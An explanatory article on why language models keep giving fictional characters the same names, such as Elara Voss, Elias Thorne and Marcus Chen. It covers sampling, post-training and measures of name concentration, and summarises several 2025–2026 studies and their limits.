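# Why language models repeat the same names, places and characters in fiction

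## What are the repeated names, and how is a story-writing model made?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, reuse a small set of names for the characters in their fiction. Their science-fiction stories often feature a physicist called Elara Voss, and their stories in general often feature a lighthouse keeper called Elias, sometimes with the surname Thorne. A software developer is likely to be called Marcus Chen, at least in stories by Anthropic's Claude. Models from several companies produce Elara and Elias for users who have no contact with one another. A *default name* is one that a model gives to invented characters far more often than human writers do.

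*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) includes a typical story that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote from the prompt "write a story". The lighthouse is an obsidian spire that signals to the stars, but its keeper is the usual one: "Elias had been the keeper for forty years." Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four models, most of them small, and more than half of the stories contain a lighthouse.

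### How people noticed

Stephen Follows, who studies film industry data, ran into an early case while using AI to write a feature screenplay for a producer. For a time, about half of the film ideas it generated were about a character called Sarah. To see how unusual this was, he checked 440,956 cast credits from 8,415 films released between 2000 and 2021. Sarahs made up 0.38% of the named characters, and John, the most common name, made up only 2.71%. The comparison is loose because it sets leading characters against whole casts, and because "about half" is Follows's impression of a model he does not name. But Sarah was also among the three most common women's names in the films, so the model exaggerated a habit screenwriters already had.

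Elara Voss has no such human precedent. The journalist Max Read asked "Who is Elara Voss?" in a 2025 issue of the newsletter Read Max, and found nobody of that name in US public records and no such character in any book published before 2023. The earliest use Read found was a character sketch posted online in August 2023. Within about a year, the name and similar ones (Elara Vex, Elena Voss, Elias Vance) had become so common that frequent users and AI writing apps were developing prompts to keep them out. Users reported them from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Grok, which are made by six different companies. The stories also tended to share a plot in which Dr. Voss is isolated, close to a breakthrough, and investigating some "anomaly" while her instruments pulse.

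Read relayed a guess that the names came from the large amount of fan writing about video games that models had absorbed. Characters in these games include Lilian Voss of *World of Warcraft* and Elara Dorne of *Star Wars: The Old Republic*. Read also expected the next generation of models to drop the name Elara, but it appears in 13% of the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected in 2026.

By December 2025 people who follow baby names had noticed too. Appellation Mountain's *Names in the News* (2025) reported that Laura Wattenberg of the site Namerology had made Elara the 2025 Name of the Year. Vice's *This Is the Perfect Baby Name According to AI* quotes her reason, which was that a name "extremely rare" among humans had become "a smash hit" in generative AI, in everything from math problems to novels. Nameberry's *Elara* confirms that the name is rare, with American parents giving it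 to 208 girls in 2024, about one in 7,800. Parents found it without help from chatbots, since 175 girls received it in 2018.

Elias Thorne was the last of these names to surface. Early in 2026 the software engineer Daniel May found on Google Trends that searches for the name began only in late 2025 and then rose sharply, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*. May also gave several chatbots, including Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini, the prompt "tell me a story", and often got stories about lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* credits May with the discovery. The search data show when the public came across the name, in self-published books and elsewhere, which may be well after models began to produce it. Read's 2025 list already included both halves of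 the name, in Elias Vance and Aris Thorne.

The name Marcus Chen comes mainly from one company's models. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models for fictional experts, using 30 prompts for each condition. Claude models favoured Elena Vasquez, often with Marcus Chen as her colleague. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers, and GPT models produced Elara Voss in up to 23%. The defaults also change between versions. Elena Vasquez fell from 66% of single-expert answers in Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, to 6% in Sonnet 4.6 (from about twenty answers to two). Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to deliberate suppression by the developer, but they have no direct evidence of this, and an ordinary change of training data could have had the same effect.

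### A name as a random draw

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, a random draw picks one token, and the program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. This is *next-token prediction* followed by *sampling*. If *z* stands for a token's logit, the probability of token *i* is

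p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens *j*, and *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that the user or the developer chooses. At a temperature of 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour the front-runner more strongly, and as *T* approaches 0 the most probable token wins every time. Higher values level the field.

Suppose that a story has reached the words "The keeper's name was ..." and that only four names are possible. With invented numbers, temperature acts on them like this:

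| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 72% | 50% | 37% |
| Thomas | 18% | 25% | 26% |
| Henrik | 7% | 15% | 20% |
| Walter | 3% | 10% | 17% |

Elias is the most common name at every setting. Brzozowski and Chung sampled at a temperature of 1, so the repetition they found comes from the models' probabilities rather than from low-temperature sampling.

The blogger Jochen Voss became curious when Claude kept inventing people with the surname Voss, and ran an experiment that shows these probabilities. In *AI Names*, Voss reports sending Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same request 100 times for each of several roles, asking only for the name of a character in a novel. For a software developer, the answer was Marcus Chen all 100 times. A name with a probability of 97% would come up 100 times in a row only about one time in twenty, so the true probability is probably higher.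 For "the protagonist", the most frequent full name was Mara Chen, which came up 11 times. Marcus Chen came up once, and 40 of the 100 protagonists had the first name Elena. The model therefore has a different distribution of names for each context, and some of these distributions are extremely narrow.

Once the model has drawn a name, that name is part of the text, and every later probability depends on it. The first name affects the surname, for example. Of Voss's 100 spaceship pilots, 66 had the first name Kira, and 65 of those had a surname beginning with V, such as Voss, Vance or Vex. Only one of the nine pilots called Zara did. One character's name can also affect another's. When Brzozowski and Chung asked Claude Opus 4 for two scientists, Elena Vasquez appeared in 37% of the answers and Marcus Chen in 27%. Independent draws would have put them together in about 10% of the answers,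 but they appeared together in 20%. With 30 prompts that is a difference of about three answers, though most of the other Claude versions show the same tendency. Names affect the plot too, since some continuations are more likely for a keeper called Elias than for one called Walter. The setting can also come first and make a particular name more likely, as in the story of the obsidian lighthouse.

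A new request normally starts from the prompt alone, without the stories that other users received. A thousand requests with the same prompt are therefore a thousand draws from one distribution, and if Elias has a probability of 50%, about 500 of the keepers will be called Elias. A human novelist would avoid a name they had already used. Each reader sees only one story, with a reasonable name in it, which may be why people took some time to notice the pattern.

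### Where the probabilities come from

Developers build a chatbot in stages, starting by training a network to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. The result is a *base model*, which continues any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Training lowers a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. The average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 2% of comparable passages call the keeper Elias, the best prediction for Elias is 2%, and a model that gave it 50% would get a larger penalty on all the passages with other names. A good base model should therefore be about as varied as its sources.

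All training after the base model is called *post-training*. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers collect example prompts with answers worth imitating and train the model on them with the same next-token penalty. The variety of names now depends on a much smaller body of text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo 3 model, so outsiders can compare the two stages. The base model's data contains about 3.89 billion documents, and Hamilton and Mimno counted 68,674 stories in the SFT data.

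The next stage, *preference tuning*, trains the model on judgments of answers instead of examples to imitate. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices and score each answer with a single number, the *reward*. The language model then generates answers, and training raises the probability of those with a high reward. A penalty keeps the model close to the *reference model*, the version from which preference tuning started, because maximizing reward without a penalty tends to produce odd text that scores well. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't need a separate reward model. It uses the compared pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference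 model as the baseline. Many developers add further reinforcement learning, in which the reward may come from an AI judge or, for mathematics and code, from a program that checks the answer. OLMo 3 went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, and the last two stages together contained about 10,000 stories.

For names, the change of goal matters more than the details of each method. Next-token training penalises a model that uses the name Elias too often. A reward normally applies to one answer at a time, so the thousandth story about Elias can receive as high a reward as the first, because the judge does not see the other 999. Only the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model helps preserve the original spread of names.

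### Mode collapse, model collapse and repetition within a story

Repeating a phrase or plot turn every few paragraphs within a story is a different fault from reusing a name across independently generated stories, but informal counts sometimes combine the two. Read quotes a Reddit user who found that Google's small Gemma model had used Elara "39 times in 3 separate stories". An average of 13 uses per story is unremarkable for a heroine's name. The relevant finding is that all three stories had the same heroine, though three is a small sample. The two faults also need different remedies. Some samplers lower the logits of tokens already in the text, which can break a loop within a story but doesn't stop the next story from using the same name.

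*Mode collapse* is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few of the many acceptable answers. In statistics, the mode is the most frequent value in a distribution. Writers on language models were using the phrase by 2022, the date of essays by the pseudonymous Janus and by Gwern Branwen in the *'AI mode collapse' directory* on Branwen's website. Hamilton and Mimno define it more narrowly, as overfitting to a small set of training samples, which, unlike the broader definition, specifies a cause.

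*Model collapse* has a similar name but refers to the loss of variety over generations of models, each trained on the output of earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. Rare material disappears first because a finite sample of a model's output tends to miss it, so it is missing from the next model's training text. Mode collapse can appear in a single model, even one trained entirely on text written by people. The two can still reinforce each other. Read suspected that companies were training on the responses of one another's models, which could pass a default name from one model to the next.

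One explanation of the default names is that they, or very similar names, are common in the training text, and models reproduce them. The rival explanation is that a base model still produces a wide range of names, and post-training narrows it to a few.

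## How is the repetition of names measured?

Both explanations imply some repetition, so choosing between them requires measuring how much there is and at which stage of training it appears. Researchers use several measures of *name concentration*, the degree to which a few names account for most characters across many separately generated stories. These measures can give conflicting results for the same set of stories.

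### Counting stories and counting words

The simplest measure is the share of stories that contain a given name. Hamilton and Mimno had a small language model extract the characters' first names from their 20,000 stories, and found Elias in 26.5% of the stories and Mara in 16.7%. They also counted every mention of each name, and by this measure Mara is more common, with 5,200 occurrences per million words compared with 2,428 for Elias. The collection contains 12.8 million words, so stories that include the name Mara use it about 20 times on average, while stories that include Elias use it about six times. Occurrences per million words therefore combine repetition across stories with repetition within them.

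Counting names per million words allows a comparison with novels, which are much longer than a chatbot's stories and have more characters. Elias occurs 2.7 times per million words in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, and about 900 times as often in the generated stories.

Such ratios become unstable when a name is rare in human writing. Elara's frequency in the same novels rounds to zero. In a collection of 272,600 stories that people wrote for a Reddit forum, the name occurs six times, in three stories, which makes it about 37,000 times as frequent in the generated stories. One more Reddit story with six mentions of Elara would halve that ratio. When the baseline is the fiction in OLMo 3's web data, the ratio is only about 1,000. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) reports a ratio of 85,513 for Google's Gemma 3 12B, using 2,000 pieces of creative writing and a different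 human baseline. These ratios are so large mostly because human writers rarely use the name.

For common names, the ratio can be low even when a model heavily overuses them. John accounts for 2.71% of the named film characters that Follows counted, so a model that called every character John would have a ratio of only 37. Ratios are more useful for finding words that a model may overuse, and Paech and colleagues use them to make a separate list for each model.

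Some figures measure the share of stories that contain any word from a list. Hamilton and Mimno's best-known result is that 88.3% of the stories contain at least one of 11 words, but only three of those words are names. The percentage also depends on the length of the list, rising to 98% when 50 more words are added.

### The top five names and Shannon entropy

Other measures use the full distribution of names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports several of these for each of 20 models, which generated a total of 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German.

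One measure is the share of characters who have one of the five most frequent names. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how evenly the share is spread among those names. The total is 45% whether each name has 9% of the characters or one has 41% and the other four have 1% each, although readers would find the second set much more repetitive.

A simple count of different names also gives a name that appears once the same weight as a name that appears 75 times, and it grows with the number of named characters. A model that starts naming its minor characters will get a higher count even if its most common names remain as common as before.

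*Shannon entropy* takes all the frequencies into account. If *p(i)* is the share of characters with name *i*, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

and its unit is the bit. It is 0 if all characters have the same name, and 3 bits if eight names are equally common. Rare names have a considerable influence on the result, and a small sample misses many of them. Small samples therefore tend to underestimate both the entropy and the number of different names, a bias noted in the ecological study *How does variation in total and relative abundance contribute to gradients*. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also report *evenness*, which is the entropy divided by the highest value possible for that number of names. Evenness can mislead on its own, because a model that used only two names, equally often, would get a perfect score.

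### Collision probability

Suppose someone lists all the named characters in a set of stories and draws two of them at random. The *collision probability* is the chance that the two share a name. If there are *N* characters and *c(i)* of them have name *i*, the first draw produces that name with a probability of c(i)/N. This leaves c(i) − 1 characters with the name among the remaining N − 1, so the probability that the second draw matches is (c(i) − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying these and adding up the results for all names gives

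SR = Σ c(i)(c(i) − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Mozo Quesada and colleagues call the measure the Slop Ratio (SR). "Slop" is slang for poor or formulaic AI output. The ratio is 0 if every name is different and 1 if all the characters share one name. Names that appear only once add nothing to the ratio.

The reciprocal, 1/SR, is the *effective number of names*. A value of 10 means the set is as concentrated as one with ten equally common names, however many different names it contains.

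Other fields have long used the same calculation. Ecologists apply it to species and call it the Simpson index. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* places its reciprocal in a family of effective numbers and describes it as giving most weight to abundant species and very little to rare ones. Surname researchers call the measure isonymy and its reciprocal the "effective surname number", a term used in *Regional surname affinity*.

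Lee, Jo and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of popularity in given names*, applied the index to people born in Korea, Quebec and the United States in the twentieth century. They chose it because it is less sensitive to the total number of names. In their data, the diversity of Korean women's names fell sharply around 1940, when the Japanese colonial government was forcing Koreans to adopt Japanese-style names. Names ending in "Ja" rose to almost 40% of the total.

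Collision probability also misses some things:

- It leaves out characters without names. Only 65% of the 88,919 characters that Mozo Quesada and colleagues extracted had proper names, and most of the others were figures such as "the detective". Llama 3.3 70B named so few characters (about 30) that they excluded it from their averages.
- It takes no account of a character's importance. Suppose that every story has a hero called Elias and four minor characters whose names occur nowhere else. Elias is then one character in five, so SR is about 0.04, equivalent to 25 names, even though every reader meets an Elias. The share of stories containing the name, at 100%, would show the problem immediately.
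- It treats similar names as completely different. Kael and Kaelen count as two names, just as Kael and Walter do.

### One hundred spaceship pilots

The 100 pilots' names that Voss obtained from Claude Sonnet 4.5 make a convenient example, because each answer contains exactly one character. There were 31 Kira Vosses, 19 Kira Vances, 10 Kira Vexes, five Zara Kincaids and four Kael Vosses. Another four names came up twice each, and 23 came up once. Counted by full name, the sum is

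31×30 + 19×18 + 10×9 + 5×4 + 4×3 + 4×(2×1) = 1,402

Dividing by 100 × 99 = 9,900 gives an SR of 0.142, or about 7 effective names. With a sample of only 100, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 11.

Counted by first name, there were 66 Kiras, nine each of Zara, Kael and Kade, three Kestrels, two Karas, one Kess and one Kace. The sum is now 4,514, which gives an SR of 0.456, or about 2 effective names. The other measures, calculated from the same answers, change too:

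| Counted by | Different names | Share of top five | Entropy | SR | Effective names (1/SR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 32 | 69% | 3.69 bits | 0.142 | 7.1 |
| Surname | 26 | 79% | 3.07 bits | 0.216 | 4.6 |
| First name | 8 | 96% | 1.73 bits | 0.456 | 2.2 |

Even the first-name figures may be too generous, since 91 of the 100 pilots have a first name beginning with K.

For stories, it is usually better to compare first names, because many characters have no surname. When Voss asked for the name of the protagonist's wife, Claude gave only first names, and 80 of the 100 were Eleanor. For the husband, it sometimes included a surname, so answers such as "Michael" and "Michael Chen" count as the same name only if one compares first names.

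Counting full names rather than first names can also change how effective a remedy appears. Mozo Quesada and colleagues count full names in their main analysis, where their most effective remedy reduces the average SR to 0.004, compared with 0.010 for the runner-up. But about 40% of the names it produces include a surname, compared with 3 to 5% in ordinary output, so it can repeat a first name with a different surname without registering a collision. Counted by first name, its SR is 0.0100 and the runner-up's is 0.0108, so most of its advantage disappears.

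The prompt matters at least as much as the unit. The software developers, all called Marcus Chen, have an SR of 1 by any count. The other requests differed only in the description of the character:

| Character requested | Effective full names | Effective first names |
|---|---|---|
| A software developer | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A woman living in York, UK | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| A spaceship pilot | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| The protagonist | 34 | 5.2 |

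All 100 women from York were called Eleanor, but they had 15 different surnames between them. Someone who tested only protagonists and counted full names would conclude that the model's names were fairly varied.

Pooling the answers to different prompts can hide this. The developers and pilots together have an SR of 0.28, which describes neither group. Results from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. Hamilton and Mimno asked for a story without giving a subject, while Mozo Quesada and colleagues required each story to include five given items in a fixed order. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also pooled four languages in each model's score.

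### Known and emergent names

Testing a remedy by counting how often a list of overused names still appears cannot detect new default names. Suppose a user bans the nine pilots' names that came up more than once. In the next 100 answers, none of the nine appears, but 37 pilots are called Kira Venn and the other 63 all have different names. The count for the listed names falls to zero, which suggests complete success, but the SR is 0.135, almost the same as before.

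Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore divide SR into two parts. A name is *known* if it belonged to at least 2% of the named characters in that model's ordinary output, before any countermeasure. All other names are *emergent*. Each name contributes its own term to the sum, so the terms can be added up separately:

SR = SR(known) + SR(emergent)

In the example, the known part falls from 0.142 to 0 and the emergent part rises from 0 to 0.135. This rise of new default names after the old ones are banned is called *displacement*. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found it when they gave models lists of forbidden names. The 2% threshold is arbitrary, but it has little effect on how a model's ordinary output is divided, because a name just below it adds only about 0.0004 to SR.

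Lists also transfer poorly between languages. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the 50 most frequent names in each pair of languages, the overlap was equivalent to only about nine shared names. SR needs no list, so the same formula works for any language or model, but dividing names into known and emergent requires a sample of the model's earlier output.

### How much repetition is normal?

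Human writers reuse names too, so an SR of zero would be unnatural. Follows's film data allow a rough comparison. Apart from a negligible sampling correction, SR cannot be higher than the share of the most common name. John's share therefore limits the SR for first names in films to 0.027, equivalent to at least 37 effective names. The actual number is probably much higher, because the 50 most popular male names together cover only 28% of male roles. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found an average SR of 0.073, or about 14 effective names, for models without any countermeasure. They counted full names, but so few characters had surnames that the comparison is reasonable.

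Repetition of full names can be compared with that in films. The most common full name, John Smith, occurs only 92 times in all the films registered on IMDb, according to Guinness World Records' *Most common character name in movies*. Real populations provide a baseline for surnames. *Surnames and Y-Chromosomal Markers Reveal Low Relationships in Southern Spain* gives a collision probability of 0.0043 for Spain, based on the country's 100 most common surnames, which corresponds to about 230 effective surnames.

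A method for reducing repetition can reduce it too much. The strictest version of the method that Mozo Quesada and colleagues developed reuses names less often than human fiction does, and they recommend a milder setting to writers who want a natural level of repetition. They have not yet established what that level is.

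## How few names, places and occupations do current models use?

The prompt "write a story" leaves the characters, setting and plot to the model. Hamilton and Mimno ran this prompt and four rewordings, such as "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each on four models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and the Allen Institute's OLMo 7B Thinking. This produced 5,000 stories per model, averaging about 640 words each.

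"Lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and "light" in 84%. Two-thirds of the stories contain at least one of "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias". Villages are the second most common setting, at 21%, followed by attics at 10%. Keeper is by far the most common occupation. Clockmakers, bakers, fishermen, librarians, mayors and conductors each appear in 2 to 7% of the stories. Hamilton and Mimno point out that the jobs suggest an idyllic, pre-modern world, and that some on their longer list, such as restorer and caretaker, involve looking after things.

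### Choosing the 11 words

The share of stories that contain one of the 11 words, 88.3%, depends on how those words were chosen. A small model listed the first names, settings and occupations in each story, and Hamilton and Mimno discarded anything that did not occur in the text. They then split the entries into single words, so that "lighthouse keeper" became "lighthouse" and "keeper". For each story they kept one name, one setting word and one occupation word, choosing whichever was most common in the whole collection. They also dropped words that came from fewer than half of the models.

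This left 71 names, 247 setting words and 345 occupation words. Changepoint analysis, a statistical method that finds where the pattern in a series of numbers changes, separated the few words that cover most stories from the many that cover few. The first group was three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations and one setting. When the 50 next most common words are added to this group, 49.1% of the stories contain a name, an occupation and a setting from it.

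Several of these steps favour common words. If a story has both an Elias and a Walter, only Elias counts, so the stories contain many more names than the 71 on the list. Splitting the entries breaks up place names such as "Whispering Woods", which a Reddit user quoted in Read Max found as hard to avoid as Elara. Because the words come from the same stories used to calculate the 88.3%, the list fits these stories better than it would fit stories from other models.

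Even so, the figure is far higher than in human writing. At most 1.4% of the 272,600 Reddit stories contain any of the 11 words, although these stories are about as long as the generated ones. The comparison somewhat favours the human writers, because they were answering many different prompts and a list chosen from their own stories would cover more of them.

### One lighthouse, several keepers

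Hamilton and Mimno write in their abstract that there is "little difference between models" in the use of the 11 words. That may be true of the list as a whole, but each of the three names comes mainly from one model. The table gives mentions per million words:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
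| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| clockmaker | 0 | 258 | 123 | 27 |
| librarian | 18 | 15 | 23 | 304 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

The name Mara appears in 3,345 stories, or 16.7% of the total, but that rate isn't typical of any of the four models because almost all of those stories are by GPT-5.4-Mini. The other three models can account for fewer than 300 of them, so at least 60% of GPT-5.4-Mini's stories must have a Mara. Gemini used the name about once in 5,000 stories.

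GPT-5.4-Mini also wrote about half of the words in the collection, because its stories are roughly three times as long as the others. This helps explain why Mara has more mentions than Elias despite appearing in fewer stories. Any rate calculated for the whole collection therefore depends more on GPT-5.4-Mini than on the other models.

Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly uses the three names, but it has the highest rates for "lighthouse" and "keeper", and it titled 56% of its stories, about 2,800, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". A test that searched only for the three names would miss almost all of this repetition.

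The 20,000 stories give precise counts for only one kind of request, because they are all in English and the five prompts are nearly the same. Hamilton and Mimno chose small models so that they could generate more stories. They say that larger models from the same families and more complex prompts produce similar results, but they publish no counts for either.

### More models and a more detailed prompt

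Mozo Quesada and colleagues fill some of these gaps. Each of their prompts listed five items that the story had to include. Between May and July 2026, each model wrote about 80 stories in English and 40 each in Spanish, French and German. Their averages count 20 models, but these are ten models and a modified version of one of them, with some counted again when they use reasoning or receive the items as a picture.

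Without any countermeasure, a model's most frequent name belongs to 20.9% of its named characters on average, and its top five names belong to 45.5%. The averages hide large differences between models. These are the results for nine of the ten models, with text prompts and without reasoning (the tenth, Llama 3.3 70B, named too few characters):

| Model | Collision probability | Effective names | Most frequent names (number of characters) |
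|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.188 | 5 | Elias (75), Elara (26) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.151 | 7 | Elara (74), Leo (24) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.135 | 7 | Elara (48), Leo (20) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.091 | 11 | Tiber (68), Elara (42) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.038 | 26 | Mira (19), Mara (9) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 0.035 | 29 | Elara (27), Lila (11) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.034 | 29 | Léo (13), Mira (11) |
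| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.032 | 31 | Leo (23), Elara (18) |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.032 | 31 | Elias (30), Liora (16) |

Roughly 40% of Gemini's named characters are called Elias. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is the only model that both studies tested, and Elias is its most frequent name in both, even though one study's prompt gave no subject and the other's specified five items. A more detailed prompt therefore does not necessarily remove a default name.

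Models from different companies share names, though usually not in the same order of frequency. Elara is among the two most frequent names for six of the nine models, and those six come from Google, Alibaba, Nvidia and DeepSeek. Other names are common in only one model. Tiber, for example, is very common in Gemma's stories but is not among the other models' leading names. Closely related models can also differ slightly. GPT-5.4 Nano's most frequent name is Mira, while Mara is very common in GPT-5.4 Mini's stories.

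### Four languages

Gemma repeats itself much more in English than its overall score suggests. All but one of its 68 Tibers are in its roughly 80 English stories, so most of those stories probably have a character with that name. The name occasionally appears as Tiberius in German, and it doesn't appear in Spanish or French.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found little overlap between the top-50 lists of different languages (0.094, or about nine shared names), but the names at the top of the lists are much more similar. The overlap measure doesn't reflect this because it gives the fiftieth name on a list the same weight as the first. Elara, Elias and Leo are among the five most frequent names in every language. Together they account for about 30% of the named characters in English and French, 23% in German and 20% in Spanish.

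In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most frequent names in the stories is among the five most frequent in the official name records that the researchers used. French is the exception, because Léo leads both lists. Léo and, in German, Elias are popular in real life but many times more common in the stories. Léo accounted for 0.7% of French births in 2020 and 16.6% of characters in the French stories. Elias accounted for 0.7% of newborns in Berlin in 2023 and 10% of characters in the German stories.

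### Reasoning and picture prompts

Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model could use these steps to reject a clichéd name, but Mozo Quesada and colleagues found no benefit in any of the four models they tested with and without reasoning. The collision probability barely changed for DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS 20B, and it rose from 0.035 to 0.057 for Nemotron and from 0.151 to 0.177 for Qwen 3.6. The researchers generated only one set of stories for each setting, so the increases may not be reliable. The lack of improvement makes sense because reasoning about one story gives the model no information about the names in the others.

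Replacing the list of items with a picture reduced the repetition in four of five comparisons. It fell most for Qwen 3.5 9B, from 0.135 to 0.014, which is equivalent to about 70 names instead of seven. This is the lowest value for any model without a countermeasure. Qwen 3.6 fell from 0.151 to 0.065 without reasoning and from 0.177 to 0.102 with it. Ministral improved only slightly, from 0.032 to 0.026, and Gemma did not improve.

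Three of the four improvements therefore come from the Qwen family, which is weak evidence for a general effect. When Qwen 3.5 received a picture, it also named fewer characters (fewer than 100 in about 200 stories, compared with at least 130 when it received text), and no name came up more than once in Spanish or German. Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest that a picture makes names more varied by tying the story to concrete details. That is possible, but they did not test this separately.

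### Pairs and trios of names

In stories with several characters, models may also repeat whole casts. Brzozowski and Chung tested this with 30 prompts asking for one fictional expert, 30 for two and 30 for three. Some prompts asked only for names, while others asked for as much as the opening chapter of a novel.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only Gemini model Brzozowski and Chung tested, paired Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova in 37% of its answers to prompts asking for two experts. Claude Sonnet 4 paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen in 23%. When asked for three experts, Claude Opus 4 added Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo to that pair in 20% of its answers. Sonnet 4, released at the same time, never produced the trio. GPT models gave Elara Voss a different partner each time, but Brzozowski and Chung tested only five GPT versions on the prompts for two experts and none on the prompts for three.

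They conclude that the names appear together far more often than expected by chance. For Claude Sonnet 4 alone, the evidence is thin. Elena Vasquez appeared in 18 of the 30 answers and Marcus Chen in nine. If the two names were independent, they would appear together in about five answers, and they appeared together in seven. The evidence is stronger across all nine Claude versions tested, with 26 joint appearances compared with about 13 expected.

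That excess has two possible explanations. Writing "Elena Vasquez" may make a model more likely to name the next character "Marcus Chen". Alternatively, some of the 30 prompts may favour both names independently. If a request for the directors of a laboratory tends to produce both, and a request for a Nobel Prize-winning duo tends to produce neither, the names will appear together unusually often even if neither affects the other. Repeating a single prompt many times, as Voss did with requests for one character, would distinguish the two explanations.

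### Did Anthropic suppress Elena Vasquez?

Brzozowski and Chung, who also traced these names into fake scholarly records, describe a decline over successive Claude versions and interpret it as deliberate suppression. They list the versions by release date. Grouping them by model line makes the pattern easier to see. Each figure is a number of answers out of 30:

| Claude version | Elena Vasquez, one expert requested | Elena Vasquez, two requested | Vasquez and Chen together, two requested |
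|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 20 | 18 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 (2026) | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (2026) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The drop from 20 answers to two between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 is much too large to be chance. In the Opus line, the figures for one expert go up and down and are compatible with no change, but the figures for two experts fall from 11 to two. Brzozowski and Chung call the decline in the answers about one expert monotonic (never reversing), but their figures rise again after Sonnet 4.5. They also give the peak as 66%, 67% or 73%. The first two are the same 20 answers rounded differently, and the third appears in a passage about trios, so it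 may come from those prompts.

They treat the timing of the changes, which occurred between releases, as a sign of active intervention. But a fixed model version keeps the same name probabilities, so any change has to appear with a new release, whatever caused it. Default names had also changed before. Elena Rodriguez, the name earlier Claude models usually gave to experts, still appeared in five of Opus 4's answers but in none from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

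Results from Voss count against a general ban on the names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never produced Marcus Chen in the tests with prompts for one expert, but when Voss asked the same model for a software developer, it used that name all 100 times. It also named five of 100 protagonists Elena Vasquez and gave another 35 the name Elena with a different surname. A company that wanted to remove these names would be unlikely to have left them so common in other contexts.

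Anthropic could still have intervened more narrowly, for instance by adding training examples with more varied names for scientists, which would affect experts more than software developers. But the name counts can't show whether such examples were meant to reduce the repetition or were part of an ordinary update. That would take a statement from Anthropic or access to its training data.

### Newer models

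Schipper (2026), in *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, tested more recent models on 1 November 2026: Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5, five GPT models from the 5.6, 6 and 6.1 releases, and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Schipper asked each model five times for ten possible names for the heroine of a fantasy novel. The 45 lists contained 450 names, 317 of them different. Isolde appeared on 35 of the lists and Elara on 17, and seven of the nine models suggested Elara at least once.

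Elara therefore still appears in models from at least two companies that were released well after Read predicted the name would disappear. But the percentages are not comparable with those for stories. A model that lists ten names has to give nine besides its first choice, so a name can appear on most lists without being the one the model would use in a story. Schipper also ran the tests mostly through coding tools, which add their own instructions to the user's request.

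The same experiment included requests for other kinds of names, and the more specific requests generally produced less variety. For a program that monitors log files, the 450 suggestions included only 128 different names, and "Spikewatch" appeared on 31 of the 45 lists. This matches the contrast Voss found between software developers and protagonists. For a video game with no description, the first suggestion was "Lanternfall" in 10 of the 45 runs, so the tendency to mention lights may extend beyond stories.

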